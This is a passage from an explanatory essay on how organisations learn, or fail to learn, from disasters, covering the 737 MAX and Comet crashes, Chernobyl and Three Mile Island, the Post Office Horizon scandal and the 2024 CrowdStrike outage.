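About a month after the crash, FAA analysts estimated that if nobody fixed the fault, it would cause at least 15 fatal accidents over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft (Roll Call, 2019). Gizmodo puts that life at 30 to 45 years, which works out to one crash every two to three years. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the analysts assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds.

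Boeing was already preparing a software change, and the FAA did not mean to leave the fault in place for decades. It had to decide whether the aircraft could fly in the meantime. Critics were therefore unfair when they later cited the estimate as proof that the FAA had knowingly accepted 15 crashes. Aerospace America reports that Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, defended the agency's decision by saying it had believed the directive was enough.

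The estimate implied that the risk of waiting was small. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 to 45 years is about one crash for every 10,000 to 14,000 years of service by a single aircraft. Fewer than 400 MAXs were flying by March 2019, so the chance of another crash in the four and a half months after the Lion Air disaster would have been only about 1 per cent. Because a second crash did happen in that time, either the FAA was extremely unlucky or, more probably, the estimate was far too low.

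The assumption about pilots was the weakest part. Fifteen crashes, with one crew in 100 failing, implies about 1,500 faults. The same number of faults would cause 150 crashes if ten crews in 100 failed. Three crews are known to have met the fault on passenger flights, and two of them crashed. The sample is tiny, and neither Lion Air crew had seen the directive, but Ethiopian Airlines had sent it to its pilots. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor but then could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. They appear to have switched the motor on again shortly before the crash.

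Neither the FAA nor Boeing made the analysis public at the time, according to International Business Times, so outsiders could not challenge the assumption. The analysis was revealed at a congressional hearing in December 2019. In 2022 a panel of the National Academies of Sciences made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's method, but, according to The Columbian, the agency declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the panel.

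China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, and European regulators followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after most of the world. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to push the nose down only once per event, and the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

### Why one crash was not enough

| | Comet | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| First passenger service | May 1952 | May 2017 |
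| First crash in the pair | 10 January 1954 (35 deaths) | 29 October 2018 (189 deaths) |
| Action taken | Ten-week halt and many modifications | Instructions to pilots |
| Second crash | 8 April 1954 (21 deaths) | 10 March 2019 (157 deaths) |
| Time between crashes | 88 days | 132 days |

A single crash usually fits several explanations, and the people who built and approved the aircraft tend to look first at those that don't contradict their own tests. A second crash in similar circumstances rules out many of these explanations. Both Comets broke up near the top of a climb from Rome, and de Havilland had modified the second to prevent most of the suspected faults, so Hall's team turned to metal fatigue in the cabin.

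This explanation fits the MAX less well because flight recorder data had already indicated the cause. The FAA's mistake was to rely on a remedy it had not properly tested. It expected crews to diagnose a confusing fault within seconds, just as the minister in 1954 had expected one of a set of guesses to be right. Both regulators should have asked how likely the remedy was to work if its main assumption was wrong.

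Those who wanted to stop flights also bore the burden of proof, much as under Kehoe's rule on leaded petrol. Regulators wanted strong evidence before grounding an aircraft they had certified. Grounding a fleet is expensive, and the cost is obvious immediately, while nobody can identify the crash it prevented.

Regulators can act before anyone dies, as the FAA did in January 2013 when it grounded Boeing's 787 after batteries overheated on two aircraft in nine days. Only about fifty 787s were in service, so the decision disrupted fewer passengers than grounding the MAX after its first crash would have.

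### The institutions that help aviation learn

Neither Comet carried a flight recorder. David Warren, an Australian scientist who took part in discussions of the crashes, proposed a device that could survive an accident and would record pilots' voices and instrument readings. Australia made cockpit voice recorders compulsory in the 1960s, and other countries followed. Hall's team needed months of testing and salvage to explain the Elba crash, whereas investigators got a strong lead from the Lion Air recorder within days.

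Independent investigators matter because an investigation may expose the regulator's own mistakes. The committee that cleared the Comet in 1954 was made up of the airline, the manufacturer and the board that had recommended the aircraft for approval. Hall's establishment answered to a different ministry and had played little part in the cabin's design, so it had less reason to trust the earlier tests. In the United States, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent in 1974. The board can recommend changes but cannot make rules, so it rarely has to defend one. Under international agreements, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that built it takes part.

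Confidential reporting lets airlines learn from flights that end safely. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

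The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. NASA has run it since 1976, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can penalize them. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually escapes a penalty. Nuclear operators later began sharing reports of events that could have led to accidents, and some researchers want similar reporting for AI incidents.

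Such a system helps only if somebody acts on the reports. In November 2018 an American pilot used it to complain that the MAX's manual was badly inadequate, but the public learned of this only after the Ethiopian crash. The system also depends heavily on what pilots choose to write down, and the Lion Air crew's account of the 28 October flight was incomplete.

Regulators can also ground every aircraft of a type. Each country controls its own airspace, so the FAA could not keep the MAX flying abroad once other governments lost confidence in it. As with the measurements of Antarctic ozone, other organisations could correct one organisation's mistake.

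### How safe flying has become

In 2024, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the number of passenger boardings per passenger death. The table combines their figures as reported by ScienceAlert and the Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*.

| Period | Boardings for each passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
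| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

Flying has become about twice as safe every ten years, and passengers are now roughly 39 times safer than in 1968–77, according to MIT News. The most recent period in that comparison includes both MAX crashes. The risk remains far greater in the group of countries with the worst safety records, although it has roughly halved there too (AFP, 2024).

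Deaths vary widely from year to year around these averages. At one death per 13.7 million boardings, five billion boardings a year would mean about 365 deaths, so one crash of a large airliner can account for most of a year's total. Fortune (2025) returned to the same study after a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. An Air India crash that June killed 260 people, including some on the ground. Neither accident is enough to show that the long improvement has ended.

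Barnett and Reig Torra measured the improvement but did not show how much of it came from learning after accidents. Better engines, navigation and weather radar also made flying safer. Still, investigators' findings often prompted improvements, as the Comet inquiry's did with cabin testing, and half a century of such findings probably made more than a little difference.

Aviation is unusually well suited to learning from failure, for several reasons, almost none of which applied to leaded petrol. Crashes are easy to see, and most leave wreckage or recordings that investigators can examine. Even the worst crashes kill hundreds of people rather than millions, and they don't spread to other aircraft. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft many times a day, so faults recur often enough to study, and a repair to one design can protect the whole fleet. Pilots share the danger with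 their passengers, so they have good reason to report it.

As aircraft become safer, regulators have fewer crashes to learn from and have to act on smaller events. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet, and everyone on board survived. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day.

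## Chernobyl: a known flaw that operators were not told about

Serious reactor accidents are so rare that nuclear operators learn mostly from precursors, smaller events with the same cause as a later disaster. Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986, seconds after an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The operators on duty did not know that the shutdown system could briefly speed up the nuclear reaction, although Soviet engineers had known this for more than two years and had measured the effect in Unit 4 itself.

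### How steam and control rods could raise the power

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. A reactor's power holds steady if each split leads on average to exactly one more. Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons so that they split atoms more readily, and water flowing through about 1,700 tubes carries away the heat.

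The water also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs far fewer, so when the water boils, the reaction can speed up, produce more heat and boil more water. In most Western reactors, water rather than graphite slows the neutrons, so losing water slows the reaction.

Operators can usually keep up with changes in a reactor's power because just under 1 per cent of the neutrons emerge seconds late. A small surplus of neutrons grows only as fast as these late ones appear. If the surplus exceeds their share, the reaction multiplies without them, too fast for anyone to stop. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), an International Atomic Energy Agency report that reprints two Soviet investigations, the designers wrongly calculated that if an RBMK lost its water, the surplus would rise to twice that share and then fall, so the reactor would shut itself down. Later calculations put the surplus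 at five times that share, with no fall afterwards.

The other flaw was in the control rods, which operators lower into the core to absorb neutrons. A length of graphite hung below most of the rods to keep water out of the space a raised rod left behind. But the graphite was shorter than the core, so when a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite first pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

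This mattered little if many rods were already partly inserted, because their absorbing sections began to work at once. Operators used a figure called the reactivity margin, roughly the equivalent number of rods, out of 211, still in the core. Calculations after the accident showed how much the shutdown system depended on this margin.

| Margin when shutdown begins | Effect on the reaction |
|---|---|
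| About 30 rods | Strong slowing |
| About 15 rods | Weak slowing for the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Speeding up for the first eight seconds |

### The night of the test

If a nuclear station loses its outside electricity supply, its cooling pumps need another source of power until the diesel generators start. The staff at Chernobyl wanted to find out whether a turbine still spinning after its steam was cut off could power the pumps in the meantime. They should have tested this before Unit 4 entered service in December 1983.

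The operators began reducing power early on 25 April, but that afternoon the grid controller in Kiev asked them to keep supplying electricity, and the reactor ran at half power for another nine hours. At 00:28 on 26 April, while an operator was switching between control systems, the reactor's heat output fell from about 500 megawatts to 30. The plan required at least 700. Investigators never established why the output fell so far.

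Meanwhile xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the fuel, as it does after a reduction in power. The staff raised more control rods to compensate, but the power only got back up to 200 megawatts. They went ahead with the test anyway.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:03–01:07 | Operators start two extra pumps, as planned. Water now enters the core close to boiling. |
| 01:22:30 | The computer records data from which engineers later calculate a margin of 8 rods. |
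| 01:23:04 | The test begins. Four of the eight pumps start to slow down. |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency button. |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms show power rising too fast. |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm indicates that a fuel tube has burst. |
| 01:24 | The log records severe shocks and rods stuck partway down. |

The operators probably didn't know that the margin had fallen to 8. The equipment that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the controls and took ten to fifteen minutes to produce a figure.

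Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who led a later Soviet investigation, told Nuclear Engineering International that the operator pressed the shutdown button because the test was over. His commission had earlier reported that it could not establish the reason. The instruments recorded no rise in power before the operator pressed the button. As the rods came down, power surged at the bottom of the core, fuel broke apart, and the water around it flashed into steam, which raised the power further. The pressure lifted the reactor's lid, which weighed at least a thousand tonnes.

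The institute that designed the reactor later calculated that the control rods alone could not have caused the accident. IAEA experts accept that the first trigger is uncertain, but think the rods were probably decisive.

### The warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, damaged part of the core and released radioactivity. The operators had let the margin fall well below 15 rods. A government commission understood that the design was at fault and in 1976 recommended work on a faster shutdown system. The official explanation, however, was a badly made fuel tube, and staff at other RBMK stations did not learn that the design was at fault.

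Operators did receive a new rule to shut the reactor down if the margin fell below 15 rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the Chernobyl test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread across a very large core. Nobody told them that the emergency button might not work if the margin was too low. An operator who thinks that breaking a rule will only make the power uneven may well break it to finish a test.

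In late 1983, physicists starting up a new RBMK reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania found that lowering individual control rods could speed up the reaction. *Reasons and scale of the accident*, published by the Chornobyl power station, says that tests on Unit 4 documented the same effect that December. The design institute, NIKIET (1984), described the Ignalina results in a letter dated 2 February.

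NIKIET told the RBMK stations that it intended to limit the number of rods operators could fully raise to 150, but this limit never entered the operating rules. It would have been a weak safeguard, since it allowed a margin as small as three to five rods. Engineers had also proposed redesigning the rods, which would have removed the flaw. The Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science, warned that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. According to the IAEA report, many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the rods were dangerous would never arise.

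The remedies were fairly easy. Less than six weeks after the explosion, the authorities announced changes that included keeping almost every rod at least 1.2 metres inside the core. These changes had been delayed for more than two years, mostly because nobody with the power to make them had treated them as urgent.

Steinberg blames economics. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export more oil and gas, and it could not make enough of the heavy steel vessels that its other main type of reactor needed. By 1986, fourteen RBMKs produced just over half of the country's nuclear electricity (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Until 1984, the safety regulator was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Unlike the Chinese officials who hid the famine for fear of punishment, Soviet engineers reported the rod flaw in writing, but their reports went to organisations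 that would have had to admit a mistake and pay to correct it.

### The first diagnosis and its correction

In August 1986 Soviet scientists told experts in Vienna that "an extremely improbable combination of violations" of operating rules had caused the accident. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA, largely accepted this in its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The group praised the Soviet experts' frankness. Its report discussed the effect of steam but not the flaw in the rods.

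In May and June, the Kurchatov Institute had already compared thirteen possible explanations with the recorded data and found that only the one involving the rods fitted. Steinberg says the same institute then prepared the report for Vienna. He suspects that the ministry persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

Analysts abroad found that steam alone could hardly explain such a violent power surge, and some suggested that the control rods were the missing cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. When Steinberg's commission began work in 1990, the design institutes refused to give it the reactor's records, so its members consulted radioactive documents stored at the Soviet Supreme Court. The advisory group used the commission's findings to revise its account in a 1992 report, INSAG-7.

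| Charge against the operators in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They broke a rule against running below 700 megawatts. | No such rule existed. |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling system. | The chief engineer could authorise this, and it did not affect the accident. |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor. | The rules required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner. |
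| They ran the reactor with too few rods in the core. | True, but they did not know why it was so dangerous. |

INSAG-7 still found the operators seriously at fault for changing the test plan on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one intended.

Repairs to other RBMKs began in 1986, with little delay from the wrong diagnosis, and were one reason Steinberg doubted the official story. The diagnosis did more to delay lessons about the people who had designed and regulated the reactor. If operators had caused the accident by breaking rules, the obvious remedy was to punish them, and a court sentenced Dyatlov to ten years in prison. Foreign governments could also conclude that they had little to learn about their own designers and regulators. In a fact file for a 2006 conference, the European Nuclear Society still said that the crew had caused the accident by switching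 off safety systems.

### Three Mile Island had a warning too

Secrecy made things worse at Chernobyl, but American companies also failed to pass on a warning, even without state censorship. On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A misleading water level made the operators think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the surrounding building kept in nearly all the radioactivity.

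The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost exactly like the later accident at Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse was running at low power, and its crew found the open valve in time.

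The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that operators at another nuclear plant, Davis-Besse, had earlier made the same mistake of turning off the emergency cooling. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at the reactor manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. Relief valves like the one that failed at Three Mile Island had already stuck open nine times at plants with the company's reactors, and it had not told its customers.

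Engineers warn of many dangers that never materialise, and this warning stands out partly because an accident followed. But it described something that had already happened at a working plant. A near miss can easily reassure people because the safeguards seem to have worked. In both countries, the people who understood the danger also worked for different organisations from those who needed to know about it.

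The American regulator's investigators also blamed the operators at Three Mile Island. Time's *Human error is to blame* quotes their finding that the equipment and emergency procedures had been adequate. But the President's Commission published a broader account within seven months of the accident, whereas the corrected account of Chernobyl took more than six years. American openness made the first diagnosis much easier to challenge, although it had not got the warning to Three Mile Island.

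### Peer inspection, notification and repairs

In 1979 American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share reports of incidents and inspect one another's plants. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies, who know what to look for. The companies have a strong reason to care about one another's safety, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. In 1989, after Chernobyl, operators around the world set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

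INPO does not publish its plant evaluations. Confidentiality encourages honesty, as it does in aviation reporting, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check how well the inspections work. The inspections can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid on the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

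Governments also agreed to warn one another about accidents. Workers at a Swedish power station had detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Gittus (1986), in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*, noted that a notification scheme was awaiting adoption that August. Governments adopted it as a convention in September, five months after the explosion. It covers accidents that may spread radioactivity across borders, so it would not have required anyone to report the tests at Ignalina.

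The Soviet authorities told the IAEA advisory group that they had replaced the rods in the remaining RBMKs and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. They also reported adding 24 fast rods that could act within 2.5 seconds, requiring operators to keep more rods in the core, and using more absorbers and more highly enriched fuel to weaken the effect of steam. The group wrote only that it had "been told" of these changes. Several RBMKs still run in Russia. Lithuania closed Ignalina's two reactors in 2004 and 2009 as a condition of joining the European Union.

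### How many people Chernobyl killed

The early deaths are fairly certain. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* reports that the explosion killed two workers and that radiation sickness killed 28 people within weeks. The association is an industry body, but for later illness it cites a United Nations scientific committee. The committee attributes about 5,000 thyroid cancers to the accident, 15 of them fatal, and found no evidence of any other major effect of radiation on public health.

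Estimates of eventual deaths are far higher because they consist mostly of deaths that would be impossible to detect. Researchers usually assume that any dose of radiation adds a risk of fatal cancer in proportion to its size, about 5 per cent per sievert. If a million people each receive a hundredth of a sievert, roughly four years of natural background radiation, this assumption predicts 500 deaths. Perhaps 200,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, so no survey could pick out the extra 500. Nobody knows whether such small doses carry exactly this risk.

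The total also depends on whom researchers count. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments predicted up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. The World Health Organization estimates about 9,000 when it includes other contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Its cancer research agency estimated 16,000 for all of Europe, and two British scientists commissioned by a Green politician estimated 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the larger ones add up tiny risks over many more people.

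### What the exclusion zone shows about reversibility

INSAG-1 put the number of people evacuated from within 30 kilometres of the plant at 135,000, though later counts are closer to 116,000. The authorities moved more than 200,000 others in later years. The Soviet Union and then Ukraine kept running the plant's undamaged reactors because they needed the electricity, and the last one closed only in December 2000.

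Most people could not go home even then. Radioactive caesium, the main long-term hazard over most of the zone, decays by half every thirty years, so about 40 per cent of it remains. Some of the plutonium near the reactor will last for tens of thousands of years. Wolves, elk and other animals have done well without people, but some of the land is still unsafe to farm or live on. Even in Britain, officials restricted the sale of sheep from some Welsh hill farms until 2012.

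The ruined reactor also needs continual care. In 2016 engineers covered it with a huge steel arch designed to contain the radioactive material for a hundred years. In February 2025, during Russia's war against Ukraine, a drone blew a hole in the arch.

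## Horizon and CrowdStrike: software failures lasting sixteen years and one morning

Soviet officials at first blamed the Chernobyl disaster on the plant's operators, although nobody had told the operators about the flaw in the shutdown system. The British Post Office similarly blamed the people who ran its branches. From 1999 its new accounting software, Horizon, sometimes showed that money was missing when it wasn't, and the Post Office prosecuted branch operators for taking it.

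Errors in the Post Office's Horizon system led branch operators to lose their businesses, and sometimes their freedom, over about sixteen years. A programmer can correct a software fault and send the correction to every computer within a day, but hardly anyone believed the operators. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. That failure also began with an ordinary programming error, but everyone could see the crashed computers, and the company withdrew the update in 78 minutes.

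### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

A postmaster usually ran a branch as a small business, often with a shop attached. Horizon recorded each transaction and worked out how much cash the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office expected the postmaster to pay the difference. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*, postmasters could trace such discrepancies in the old paper accounts but not in Horizon.

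Some of the discrepancies came from bugs. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the bugs and the years they occurred. In 2015, for example, a worker at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not close, so she kept pressing Enter, and Horizon added another £8,000 each time. After four entries, the branch's accounts included £24,000 that had never arrived. The same fault had affected dozens of branches since 2010.

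Feedback about Horizon's faults came with hardly any delay. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew before the rollout that Horizon could show false losses and gains. The Post Office began installing it in about September 1999, paused that winter while Fujitsu worked on accounting errors, then resumed in January 2000 and finished around the start of 2002. Postmasters complained almost from the beginning, but the Post Office did not make each extension of the rollout depend on their reports.

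### Why complaints looked like evidence of theft

Postmasters with a shortfall they could not explain were supposed to ring a helpline. Helpline staff told many of them that nobody else was having such trouble. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, followed an adviser's instructions and saw her shortfall of about £2,000 double. Postmasters knew only about the problems at their own branch, but the Post Office and Fujitsu received complaints from across the country and could have looked for a pattern.

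A shortfall in a branch's accounts may mean that the software is wrong or that somebody has taken the money. The Post Office assumed that Horizon was right, so a postmaster who blamed the software sounded like a thief making excuses. If she covered the shortfall from her savings, the Post Office took this as accepting the debt. If she could not pay, she might sign accounts stating that the cash was there so that she could open the next morning. Signing them was the crime of false accounting, even though the missing money had never existed.

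Many postmasters faced charges of both theft and false accounting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Categories of persons affected* explains that most defence lawyers would have told them that a theft conviction probably meant prison and that admitting false accounting probably didn't. Hamilton, whom the Post Office had accused of stealing £36,000, pleaded guilty to false accounting. To anyone who did not know about the bugs, each guilty plea looked like another sign that Horizon's figures were correct.

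The number of cases should have raised doubts about Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Post Office dishonesty in Horizon scandal is reason enough for statutory public inquiry* reports that the Post Office prosecuted 736 postmasters using Horizon evidence between 2000 and 2015, almost one a week. An organisation that installs new accounting software and then finds far more unexplained shortfalls has good reason to suspect the software.

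### What the Post Office and Fujitsu did not disclose

The Post Office was the supposed victim of these thefts, and it also prosecuted them. Its security department investigated shortfalls and recommended whether to prosecute, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office investigators saw subpostmasters as enemies and that's what they became*. Admitting that Horizon made mistakes would have cast doubt on old convictions and on the debts the Post Office was collecting, and undermined a system that every branch relied on. Fujitsu had a large contract to protect, and its staff gave evidence for the prosecution.

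In the autumn of 2010, staff from both organisations met to discuss a bug that could remove a discrepancy from a branch's screen but leave it in the Post Office's central accounts. Their notes listed the risks if the bug became widely known, including its effect on court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. Within weeks a jury convicted Seema Misra, a postmaster in Surrey, of theft, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Nobody had told her lawyers about the bug. According to Computer Weekly, a Post Office lawyer wrote that the victory would deter others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

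In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu expert had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office stopped prosecuting postmasters on Horizon evidence that autumn, but lawyers for those already convicted did not see the advice until 2020. If the response delay is measured to the end of these prosecutions, it was about fourteen years. The scandal is often said to have lasted sixteen years, a count that runs to 2015. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland also continued to prosecute postmasters after 2013.

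### The presumption that a computer is working

English law made Horizon evidence hard to challenge. A 1984 statute required anyone relying on a computer record in court to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, as the Post Office was starting to install Horizon. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this rule as still in force.

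There were sensible reasons for the change. The old requirement was a nuisance when nobody seriously doubted the record, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, believed that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Without some presumption, prosecutors might have to call a software expert whenever they used a phone bill as evidence.

But Horizon's errors were not obvious, and most of the evidence needed to rebut the presumption was in Fujitsu's files. A postmaster had to persuade the Post Office to hand over records of faults when she didn't know which faults to ask about. Kehoe's critics had been in a similar position under his rule on leaded petrol.

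Horizon could also have been right nearly all the time and still been unreliable evidence against the people in court. If 14,000 branches each produced an account every month, and one account in 10,000 had a serious false shortfall, there would be about 17 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff caused another 17, the staff at half of the suspected branches would have done nothing wrong, even though 99.99 per cent of accounts were free of such errors. The Post Office often said that Horizon handled millions of transactions correctly, but this gave juries very little evidence about whether a defendant was guilty.

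In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption. A group of academics replied in *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* that both the 1984 rule and its replacement are out of date. A certificate that a computer was working would have done little for the postmasters, because a branch's equipment could run normally while a bug altered its accounts. Disclosing known faults would have helped them much more.

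### The judgment, the Act and the inquiry

Alan Bates, a postmaster in Wales who had reported problems in 2000 and later lost his contract, led about 555 people in a case against the Post Office. In December 2019, the High Court accepted in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. Mr Justice Fraser compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Post Office's lawyers acknowledged in a *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019) that it had lost "on virtually every point", apart from a finding that the latest version was relatively robust. The inquiry has since heard evidence that casts doubt on that finding too.

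The judgment left the criminal convictions in place. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them and called the prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court, but most of those convicted never appealed. Calls to exonerate everyone grew after a television drama about Bates in January 2024. On 24 May an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland soon passed its own Act. Ministers acknowledged that this would probably clear some guilty people too, but checking each case would have taken years and much of the evidence was gone.

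The inquiry estimates that about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were wrongly convicted on Horizon evidence and that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. Thousands more lost contracts or paid for losses that had not happened. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Wyn Williams, could not establish the cause of each death but considers the link a real possibility.

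In this first volume, published in July 2025, Williams concludes that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could produce errors, while the organisation maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate". The evidence for that conclusion will come in later volumes. Williams said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that he would publish the remaining five volumes together and was still some months from finishing. They had not appeared by the end of November 2026, when police were focusing on 15 suspects (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*).

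By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government has also ordered an investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon. One of those programs, Capture, was probably faulty too, so an earlier failure may have gone unrecognised.

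### The missing value in CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. It runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, so that attackers cannot easily switch it off. If a program fails there, the whole computer crashes.

CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It tested new versions of the program on its own computers first, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out several small data files a day, with rules describing suspicious behaviour. These went to every customer at once, because new methods of attack appear constantly and the company thought of the files as data rather than changes to the program.

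CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis of August 2024 traced the failure to a type of rule the company had introduced that February. The rule type had 21 fields, each to be compared with a value from the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. This did no harm as long as rules accepted anything in the last field, because Falcon then did not try to read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value there. Falcon tried to read a twenty-first value, read a part of memory it should not have accessed, and crashed Windows.

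| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Tests of the new type of rule, early 2024 | The test rules accepted anything in the last field |
| Four rules sent to customers in March and April | They also accepted anything there |
| Automatic check of the July rule | The checking program assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values |

CrowdStrike trusted these results and apparently didn't try the July rule on a real computer, which would have crashed almost immediately. De Havilland had likewise trusted the Comet's cabin because of a test that didn't match ordinary flight conditions.

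### Seventy-eight minutes to withdraw, days to repair

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In that time the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

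Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. Most of those that had crashed could not download a correction, because Falcon starts early and crashed them again at every restart. Somebody usually had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a 48-digit key, which some companies had stored on servers that had crashed too. At fifteen minutes a machine, repairing 8.5 million computers would take one person more than a thousand working years. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

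A company that runs its software on its own servers can often restore the old version for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with a ChatGPT update in 2025. CrowdStrike could easily stop sending its faulty file, but customers already had it on their own machines. People who had no part in the decision to send the file had to do most of the repair work.

### When many users share one supplier

Suppose a city has a hundred hospitals, and each one's computers fail on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about one hospital can't treat patients on a typical day, and the others can take them. If all the hospitals use the same software and it fails everywhere at once, the average number of failures is the same, but they all happen on the same day, when no other hospital in the city can take the patients.

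Dan Geer and six other computer security experts warned about this in 2003, when they argued that the world relied too heavily on Microsoft. But sharing a supplier has advantages. A large security company sees attacks on thousands of customers and can use what it learns from one to protect the rest. A hospital that chose an obscure product to avoid failing at the same time as its neighbours might well get a worse one.

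### Staged updates and the need for speed

CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch, made Falcon check for missing values, and expanded its testing. It now sends rule updates to its own computers first and then to larger and larger groups of customers, who can choose to receive them early or late. If the July rule had gone to 1 per cent of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had taken just as long to withdraw it, about 85,000 computers would have crashed.

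Outsiders have checked only part of CrowdStrike's account. Microsoft examined crash reports and confirmed that Falcon had read memory it should not have, which supports CrowdStrike's explanation of the cause. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review its code, but a review commissioned by the company is weaker than an independent inspection, and most of the public evidence about the new release process comes from CrowdStrike itself. Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, though it also sells a competing product.

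The case for sending security updates quickly is strong. CrowdStrike reported that in 2023 criminals who had broken into one computer took an average of 62 minutes to move to others, and the fastest took about two minutes. The company has an interest in stressing this danger, but other cases also show the harm delay can do. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals, two months after Microsoft had released a fix that would have protected many of them. A staged release can even help attackers, who may study the new update and then attack customers still waiting for it.

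However, a very short stage can catch a fault that crashes a computer within moments. Limiting an update to 1 per cent of customers for the first half hour would reveal such a fault and delay everyone else's protection only by that half hour. Catching a fault that took weeks to appear would require a stage lasting weeks, which would be far too long during an attack.

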